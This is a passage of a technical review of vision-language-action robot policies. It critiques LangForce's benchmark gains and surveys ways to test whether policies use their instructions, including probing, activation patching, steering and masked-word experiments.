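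The plain-loss control lacks LangForce's queries and second branch, so its low score does not establish Lian and colleagues' conclusion that predicting the instruction from the scene is not enough. To test that, they would have to add the plain loss to the two-branch version with β = 0. If the gradient analysis is right, this new control should score close to 66.5%, because it would train almost the same thing. If it stayed near 61.3%, the gain would have to come from something in the comparison term other than scene-to-instruction prediction, such as the position of the queries or the gate.

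The baseline is the least reliable row. Lian and colleagues took it from StarVLA's results, and its four success rates (87.5%, 50.0%, 29.2% and 54.2%) are all multiples of 1/24. This suggests 24 trials per task, or 53 successes in 96 trials overall, so the uncertainty would be about ten points in either direction. The often-quoted gain of 11.3 points is measured against this rough estimate, and more than half of the gain comes from one task, putting an aubergine in a basket.

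Success on that task also varies a lot between versions of the method. With 32 queries, no second branch and no comparison term, the policy succeeded with the aubergine in 79.2% of trials, the same as full LangForce. Doubling the number of queries to 64 lowered this to 67.9%. The average across tasks also depends on β, dropping to 61.6% at β = 0.3, about the same as without the comparison term. Lian and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a five-point gain a second run would reproduce. One passage in the paper also gives the full method's average as 63.5% instead of the 66.5% in all the tables. The lower figure would cut the gain over β = 0 to 2.2 points.

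### Comparisons with other groups' results

The best outside check on LangForce's 66.5% comes from its codebase, *StarVLA* (2026), which reports up to 65.3% on the same four tasks with the same vision-language model and no comparison term. StarVLA's standard recipe runs for 100,000 steps on 16 GPUs, while Lian and colleagues report 50,000 steps on 8 GPUs with the same batch size per GPU, so the StarVLA policy may have trained on up to four times as many examples. Longer training alone may therefore produce most of LangForce's improvement. However, Lian and colleagues' published training script specifies 100,000 steps and only the Bridge data, so it isn't clear which recipe produced the 66.5%.

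Other systems now score higher. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 79.2%, and SALT reached 71.9% with a much smaller language model. But scores from different papers are hard to compare because the test setup can differ. *H-VLA* (2026) reports that the version of the test used for X-VLA, another VLA, allows 1,200 steps per trial instead of 60, so a robot can fail several times and still succeed. It also reports that this version ends the trial as soon as the robot succeeds and changes the camera position for the aubergine task.

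As with SALT, none of these SimplerEnv scores measures obedience. RoboCasa is slightly more informative, since the gap between the vision-only policy and the baseline gives a rough idea of how much language helps. LangForce raised the average there from 47.8% to 52.6%. The gains differ by type of task:

| RoboCasa tasks | Vision only | QwenGR00T | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object away and close the door or drawer | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
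| Move an object from a cutting board | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Move an object from a placemat | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Move an object from a tray | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| Move an object from a plate | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

If LangForce worked by making the policy use its instruction, the gains should be largest where language matters most. The baseline's advantage over the vision-only policy, which receives no instruction, is largest for objects on a plate, but LangForce adds nothing there. It improves the tray tasks and the tasks with a door or drawer, where the baseline did worse than the vision-only policy. Only the placemat tasks fit the expected pattern well. The baseline may already use language as well as it can on the plate tasks, but this breakdown gives little support to the idea that the average gain comes from following instructions better.

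On LIBERO-Goal, LangForce succeeded in 99.4% of trials (3 failures in 500) and the baseline in 97.4% (13 failures in 500). Lian and colleagues see this as evidence that the method weakens the shortcut, but the baseline was already using its instruction on Goal. LIBERO-Object, where the instruction is redundant, would be a better test, but they report only the standard success rate there, not what LangForce does when the instruction names a different object in the scene.

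### The real-robot tests

The strongest evidence for LangForce comes from a test in which a Franka arm had to pick up the vegetable named in the instruction and put it in a basket. Lian and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene and trained LangForce and QwenGR00T under the same protocol. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials (80.8%) and QwenGR00T in 71 (59.2%). LangForce had 4 to 9 more successes out of 30 with every vegetable. This difference is very unlikely to be chance variation between trials, although each method again had only one reported training run.

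It's less clear whether the policy improved at following instructions or at handling objects. A trial can fail because the arm picks the wrong vegetable or because it drops the right one, and the paper doesn't report these failures separately. Lian and colleagues say that failures in such simple tasks are easier to attribute to poor instruction following, but elsewhere they say that moving a single block mainly tests motor control. Counting how often each policy reached for the wrong vegetable would have answered the question.

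In an earlier test, the robot had to put one or more coloured blocks in a box. The demonstrations covered green, blue and yellow blocks, but not red ones.

| Blocks to move | QwenGR00T | π0.5 | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, familiar colour | 21/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 |
| Two, familiar colours | 14/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 |
| Three, familiar colours | 9/30 | 13/30 | 14/30 |
| One, unseen colour | 2/30 | 7/30 | 9/30 |
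| Two, unseen colour | 0/30 | 1/30 | 3/30 |

LangForce does better than its baseline in every row, but only about as well as π0.5, which has no likelihood-comparison term. The results for an unseen colour are the most relevant to language, because the policy has to connect the word "red" to a block it never had to pick up in the demonstrations. LangForce fails in 21 of those 30 trials.

In both tests, ordinary imitation already required the policy to use its instruction, because the training scenes contained several blocks or all four vegetables at once. The tests therefore don't show whether LangForce can fix a policy trained on scenes with one task each, which is the problem it was designed for. Lian and colleagues call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental, long-term solution, and present LangForce as a way to make better use of existing data.

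The queries could still serve as a goal variable, because the instruction reaches the action head only through them. An experimenter could compute the queries for "pick up the carrot" and insert them while the robot is receiving "pick up the cucumber" in the same scene. But the queries also carry all the image information the action head receives, and Lian and colleagues didn't test whether the task can be changed separately from that information.

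### Separating vision from language without predicting the instruction

BayesVLA, the method in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, uses the same decomposition but never asks the model to produce the sentence. Xu and colleagues write the policy as

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) L(ℓ | v, a)

where p(a | v) proposes actions that are possible in the scene and L scores how well each one fits the instruction. They train the two parts in separate stages, starting with the proposals.

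For grasping, AnyGrasp, a pretrained model that finds many ways to pick up the objects in an image, supplies the proposals. A second network combines these with image and text features and gives each grasp a probability. Suppose AnyGrasp gives a bottle a probability of 0.7 and a mug 0.3, and the instruction is to pick up the mug. If L is 0.05 for the bottle and 0.9 for the mug, the products are 0.035 and 0.27, so the policy picks the mug with probability 0.89. For movements after the grasp, such as pouring or opening, Xu and colleagues first train a movement generator on images alone, then add features from a vision-language model.

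This resembles speaker rescoring in navigation, but BayesVLA's scoring network learns to pick the right action without having to assign a probability to every word. No loss therefore rewards the network for guessing the instruction from the scene.

The proposals also include alternatives for the instruction to select from, which LangForce's prior does not. LangForce learns p(a | v) from the same demonstrations as the policy, so in the can-and-drawer scene it proposes only putting the can away. AnyGrasp learned from a large collection of grasps unrelated to any instruction, so it also proposes grasping other objects in the scene. However, the scoring network receives the image too, so if its training scenes each have one task, it can learn to favour the usual object regardless of the instruction. Xu and colleagues report that their method generalises better to unseen instructions than existing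 methods, but the decomposition itself doesn't rule out this shortcut.

LangForce criticises BayesVLA for needing two separate stages, with the vision part frozen in the second. *APT* (Xu et al.), a later method with the same decomposition, relaxes this by training the whole policy together in the second stage, when the instruction is added. Its first stage trains the action part of a VLA without language on half of the pretraining data. APT learns the likelihood L only implicitly, so there is no separate score to inspect. BayesVLA's scores are explicit, so one can keep the candidate grasps fixed, change the instruction and check whether the ranking changes.

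## How to test whether a policy uses the goal information it carries

BayesVLA gives each candidate grasp a score that an experimenter can inspect. In most policies, the instruction is spread across thousands of activations, and finding out what it does there takes an experiment. A goal variable must be readable, must determine the action, and must redirect the robot when someone overwrites it. Experiments differ in how much of this they can establish.

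| Test | What a positive result shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to read the instruction from a state | The state carries the instruction | Whether the policy uses it |
| Remove the instruction from the state | The policy needs something in the removed part | Whether that something is the task |
| Change the instruction in a fixed scene | The instruction determines the behaviour | Which state, if any, represents the task |
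| Replace the state with one from another instruction | The state determines the action | Whether the policy can fit the new task to the scene |
| Replace the state and also move the objects | The state works as a goal variable here | Whether it does so in other scenes |

### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. A flexible probe can score well by memorising, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained each probe on a control task. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, which the probe could learn only by memorising. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

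This control needs some changes for robots. LIBERO-Goal has ten instructions with one wording each, and a probe that can tell ten sentences apart can learn any labels for them. Real and random labels would therefore give about the same accuracy, and the probe might recognise only the sentence, not the task. A better version would train the probe on some wordings of each task and test it on others. A second probe that receives only image features would show how well the task can be predicted from the scene alone.

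Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the network never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) showed that networks can encode a linguistic property that their training task doesn't require.

π0.5, which consists of a vision-language model and a separate network, the action expert, that generates the movements, shows a similar mismatch. Grant and colleagues trained probes to identify the task from the vision-language model, and the probes' accuracy rose from 56% at the first layer to 76% at layer 13. But when they edited activations to set the task, in an experiment described below, the edits worked at layers 2 and 5 and failed at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to where to intervene. The action expert draws on every layer of the vision-language model, so it may already have picked up the goal by layer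 13.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and deleted the information. If a linear probe separates two tasks along a unit vector u, then

h′ = h − (h · u)u

is the same state without that component. The procedure trains new probes and deletes more directions until no linear probe can separate the tasks. In the language models they studied, a probe's accuracy for a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

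Suppose we delete these directions from a policy in the scene where the bowl can go in the drawer or on the stove. If the policy was using the goal information in them, the arm should still grasp the bowl competently but no longer reliably put it in the right place. If they held only an unused copy of the instruction, the arm's behavior should not change. If the arm stops working altogether, the deletion has damaged something else as well and the test is inconclusive.

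Grant and colleagues ran a removal test on information about movement rather than the task. Their linear probes explained 97 to 98% of the variance in the numerical actions, and the policy failed once they deleted the probes' directions. The policy therefore needed something in those directions, but this result is not evidence about whether it uses the instruction.

A null result is hard to interpret too. One set of experiments switched off single features extracted with sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many separate components). Depending on the model, 28 to 92% of these deletions had no effect on success. The same information may sit in several features, so that deleting one of them doesn't change the outcome.

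### Changing the instruction in a fixed scene

An instruction swap, such as Xie and Alanwar's request for a different task in the same scene, requires no access to the network. Many studies use an empty instruction instead, which is easier to score but less informative. Grant and colleagues report these success rates:

| Model | LIBERO-Object, correct instruction | LIBERO-Object, empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct instruction | LIBERO-Goal, empty |
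|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | – | – |

All three models tested on Goal fail without an instruction, as expected. On Object, the scene reveals the task and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction, yet SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, failed in all 500 trials without one. It also failed in a dozen trials with empty, one-token or irrelevant text. A policy that stalls on unfamiliar text will fail this test even if it would do the same task for every familiar sentence. The empty-instruction test therefore measures whether the policy needs some text, not whether it uses the content.

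Changing the instruction's meaning gives a better test. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction.

Grant and colleagues also changed only the name of the object in the instruction and compared the gripper's final positions. The name explained 5.7% of the variation in final position on LIBERO-Object and 1.6% on LIBERO-Goal, and neither effect was statistically significant. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to decide where to go. I don't think the LIBERO-Object result can support this, because every task in that suite ends at a basket, so the arm would finish in roughly the same place whichever object it had picked up. On LIBERO-Goal, replacing the whole instruction with one for another task cut success on the original task from 91.5% to zero,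 so the instruction clearly matters there, even if changing one noun in an otherwise familiar sentence does not.

A swap test also can't show which part of the system uses the goal, because a follower that ignores its instruction can still pass with a speaker's help.

### Replacing an internal state

Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. Let h(v, ℓ) be the state in scene v under instruction ℓ, and let M be a number that describes the resulting action. The effect of the state is

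E = M(v, ℓ; h ← h(v, ℓ′)) − M(v, ℓ)

where the arrow means that the state from instruction ℓ′ replaces the policy's own. Dividing E by M(v, ℓ′) − M(v, ℓ), the effect of changing the instruction itself, gives the share of that effect that the patched state can reproduce.

Suppose a carrot lies 10 cm to the left of the gripper and a cucumber 10 cm to the right. Let M be how far the arm moves sideways before it closes the gripper, in centimeters, with movement to the right counted as positive. M is −10 when the policy is told to pick up the carrot and +10 when it is told to pick up the cucumber. We keep the carrot instruction and patch in the state from the cucumber run. In a second trial, we first move the cucumber to 4 cm right of the gripper, but still patch in the state recorded when it was at 10 cm.

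| What the state contains | M after patching, cucumber in its old place | M after patching, cucumber moved |
|---|---|---|
| A goal variable | +10 | +4 |
| A stored movement | +10 | +10 |
| A copy of the instruction that the policy ignores | −10 | −10 |

With a goal variable, E is 20 in the old layout and the share is 1. With an unused copy, both are zero. A decoder trained on this state could recover "cucumber" every time in all three cases, so it could not distinguish them.

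Only the second trial can tell a goal variable from a stored movement, and it's where patching studies of VLAs are weakest.

### Replayed movements

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them at every step while the policy attempted a different task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's movements were then closer to those from the recorded task than to those from the instructed one.

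They repeated this on a real UR10e arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm switched to stacking in 26 of 26 trials and to the toy task in 18 of 26. It switched in none of the 49 trials without patching and in one of the 48 trials with a random direction of the same size. The random direction is an important control because any large disturbance could push a policy into some familiar behaviour.

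Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. The patched arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, while the unpatched policy found the object in its new place. They take this as evidence that VLAs store movements tied to fixed positions rather than an adaptable representation of the task.

The intervention would produce this result in almost any policy, though. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every position that contributes to the action, so the current image could no longer influence the output. They report that the patched network reproduces the recorded command exactly if it also starts from the same random noise. It is effectively replaying recorded commands, which can't adjust to an object that has moved. The result confirms that the last layers determine the action, but it doesn't show whether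 an earlier state represents the task.

A narrower experiment on the same network had the opposite outcome. A classifier using the expert's last layer could identify which of four tasks π0.5 was doing with 71.9% accuracy. Grant and colleagues replaced only the 20 of 1,024 activations that best distinguished the tasks. In three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its own task every time. The policy may not use this copy of the goal, but the intervention may also have been too small to change anything, because replacing 15 activations linked to movement had just as little effect.

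### Setting the task in the vision-language model

In a more informative experiment, the same group intervened before the policy had combined the task with the scene. They replaced the instruction with meaningless function words, such as "the" and "of", and edited the vision-language model's activations to restore the task. The action expert still had to work out the movement from the live images.

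They tried three kinds of edit. A patch replaces the states at the instruction's positions with their average under the real instruction. A per-position edit adds the difference between the real and the meaningless instruction separately at each position. The simplest edit adds one direction everywhere:

h_i ← h_i + ρ‖h_i‖u

Here h_i is the state at position i, ρ sets the strength, and u is the average difference between the two instructions, scaled to length 1. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot completed the chosen task. SmolVLA did five LIBERO-Object tasks, and the others did LIBERO-Goal tasks.

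| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Meaningless words, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Patch | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Per-position edit | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Single direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Random edit of the same size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |

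In π0.5, an edit along a single direction at layer 2 restored most of the success rate. The same kind of edit never worked in SmolVLA, where task information is spread differently across positions. It had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, possibly because that model has no separate vision-language pathway, but the screen used only three trials per task.

The patch result is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying the states at the instruction's positions is nearly the same as restoring the instruction. The single direction is better evidence of a compact goal representation. Its effect is also specific, since edits computed for a different task led π0.5 to complete the chosen task in only 2 of 150 trials. Grant and colleagues don't report how often π0.5 did the different task instead.

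Two more conditions are missing. Each edit was computed in the same scene where it was used, so it didn't have to work with the objects in new places. The meaningless words also contained no instruction, so the edit never had to override a competing one. A direction would come close to meeting all three requirements if it could make the robot pick up the cucumber when the instruction names the carrot, in a layout that wasn't used to compute the direction.

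Other groups have also steered VLAs. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) used learned features to change which object π0.5 chose on a real robot, also with an empty instruction. They also report that Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) changed the chosen object with a linear controller. Li (2026) mixed the text states of two tasks in π0 and got the robot to chain the two behaviours into a new task.

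Some steering changes how the robot moves without changing what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered OpenVLA through individual neurons. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the network's state, and comparing this vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron favours. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons that favoured words related to "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a constant value.

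In the LIBERO-Long tasks, the arm moved about 28% further when the intervention targeted the "fast" neurons than when it targeted the "slow" ones. Intervening on neurons associated with "up" had much more effect in the later layers than in only the early ones. OpenVLA evidently kept links between words and movements even though its robot training included no explanation of what an action token does. Speed and height don't specify the task, though, so a robot could respond to both and still put the can in the drawer regardless of its instructions.

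### Which words affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to compare different kinds of changes to an instruction, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* They sampled 10,000 moments from recordings of the Long suite, which is also called LIBERO-10. Each comes with camera images, an instruction and the demonstrated movement. They corrupted the instructions in five ways:

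| Change to the instruction | Effect on the action | What a policy that understood it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Weak | The same as before |
| A broader word, such as "fruit" for "apple" | Weak | The same, if only one object fits |
| An object that is not in the scene | Weak | Not carry out the original task |
| A reversed direction, such as "right" for "left" | Strong | Something different |
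| No instruction | Strong | Depends on what its designers want |

For each corrupted instruction, the method restores one layer of the action network to its state under the original instruction and measures the change in the action loss. This takes a separate run for every layer. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore relied mostly on attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

E ≈ (h_original − h_corrupted) · ∇M

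Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every layer. The estimate is accurate only if M changes almost linearly between the two states. Wulff and Cangelosi compared it with real patching in some of the layers and found a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 for π0.5. In four of π0.5's layers, the estimate for reversed directions was close to zero, while real patching changed the loss by 0.05 to 0.35. Their map of where π0.5 processes language is therefore unreliable. The paper also explains the sign of an effect in two opposite ways, so the effect sizes are safer to use than the signs.

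The results for GR00T N1.7 are more trustworthy. Language mattered mainly in the first third of its 32 layers. Replacing the object named in the instruction with one that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects, although it barely changed the overall geometry of the activations, so a small difference in activations can change the action a lot.

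The main limitation, which Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge, is that they score every prediction against the original demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator moved 10 cm to the left, but the corrupted instruction is to move right. A policy that ignores the change has a squared error of 0, one that freezes has 100, and one that correctly moves 10 cm to the right has 400, the worst score of the three. A strong effect therefore shows that the instruction influenced the action, but not that the policy interpreted it correctly.

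Weak effects also need careful interpretation, because a weak effect is desirable when a word is replaced with a synonym but suggests that the policy carried on with its usual movement when the instruction names an absent object. The test also probably understates the influence of language, because many sampled moments come from the middle of an episode, when the arm's position already shows which task is under way. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest letting the robot act on the changed instruction, or scoring it against the movement the new instruction calls for.

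### Masked words in navigation

A simpler test, which predates the current generation of VLAs, is to hide certain words in the instructions at test time. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021), Zhu, Qi and colleagues did this with nine trained navigation agents, masking either the nouns or six words including "left", "forward" and "stop". Hiding any words makes an instruction harder to follow, so they also masked the same number of random words as a control.

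The table covers four of the agents. EnvDrop is Tan and colleagues' instruction-following agent, and ARC navigates outdoors in Touchdown, a benchmark built from street photographs. The changes are relative, so −36% for EnvDrop means its success rate fell from about 50% to 32%.

| Agent and benchmark | Success, full instruction | Nouns masked | Random words instead | Direction words masked | Random words instead |
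|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| PREVALENT, R2R | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| VLN-HAMT, English RxR | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| ARC, Touchdown | 15.2% | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |

Masking nouns or direction words reduced all six indoor agents' success more than masking random words did, so the agents used both. The outdoor agents depended mostly on direction words, and masking nouns hurt them less than masking random words did. For EnvDrop, masking random words caused most of the damage that masking nouns did, so little of that damage was specific to objects.

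Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the agents connected the nouns to what they saw. They covered the objects named in the instruction in every image, so an agent told to "stop by the table" could not see the table. EnvDrop's success fell by 10%, against 8% when they covered the same number of random objects. For VLN-HAMT, the drops were 23% and 20%. An agent that looked for the named objects should have done far worse with those covered than with random ones covered. Perhaps the nouns help mainly by suggesting what kind of room to head for, which an agent can often recognise from the rest of the image.

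The evidence that some agents can count is weaker. Replacing the numbers in an instruction lowered VLN-HAMT's success rate by 6% in relative terms, and masking random words lowered it by 3%, so the two success rates differed by less than two percentage points.

As in Wulff and Cangelosi's study, these scores measure only whether the agent still completes the original route. In a stricter test, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, kept the agent's place fixed, changed the instructions about turning, stopping or approaching an object, and measured how its predicted actions changed. They found that agents could connect simple descriptions to objects, but that biases from training persisted. Both studies predate instruction followers built on large vision-language models, such as Aux-Think. These newer agents have higher success rates,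 but that doesn't show whether they use their instructions in the same way.

### How the tested models were trained

None of these studies compares a policy trained with an instruction-prediction loss to the same policy without one. Among the VLAs, π0.5 comes closest, because its developers trained it to predict subtask descriptions. But the experiments used versions further trained on LIBERO or the UR10e, and included no version trained without the subtask loss. Grant and colleagues describe the other VLAs as learning to generate actions and mention no loss for recovering the instruction. Three of them still had a goal representation that an edit could restore, so a policy can apparently acquire one without this kind of loss.

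Only some of the navigation agents were trained with an instruction-prediction loss. EnvDrop's follower trained on a speaker's descriptions, but the speaker's loss never changed the follower's weights. PREVALENT and VLN-HAMT were pretrained partly by predicting hidden instruction words from the remaining words and the images. Because this trained them to fill in missing words, the masking results are harder to compare. PREVALENT's small drop of 8% when Zhu and colleagues masked random words may reflect that training more than any difference in how it uses language to navigate.

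To test the loss itself, an experimenter would train two policies with the same demonstrations and architecture, one with the loss and one without. The experimenter would then move the objects, patch both policies with the state for a competing task, and count how often each robot carries out that task. If the loss raised that rate from 60% to 80%, about 80 trials per policy would usually be enough to detect it, but each policy would also need several training runs to rule out chance differences between runs. The easiest designs to test would be those that pass the instruction through a few known states, such as LISA with its skill codes or CoT-WAM with its eight intent tokens.
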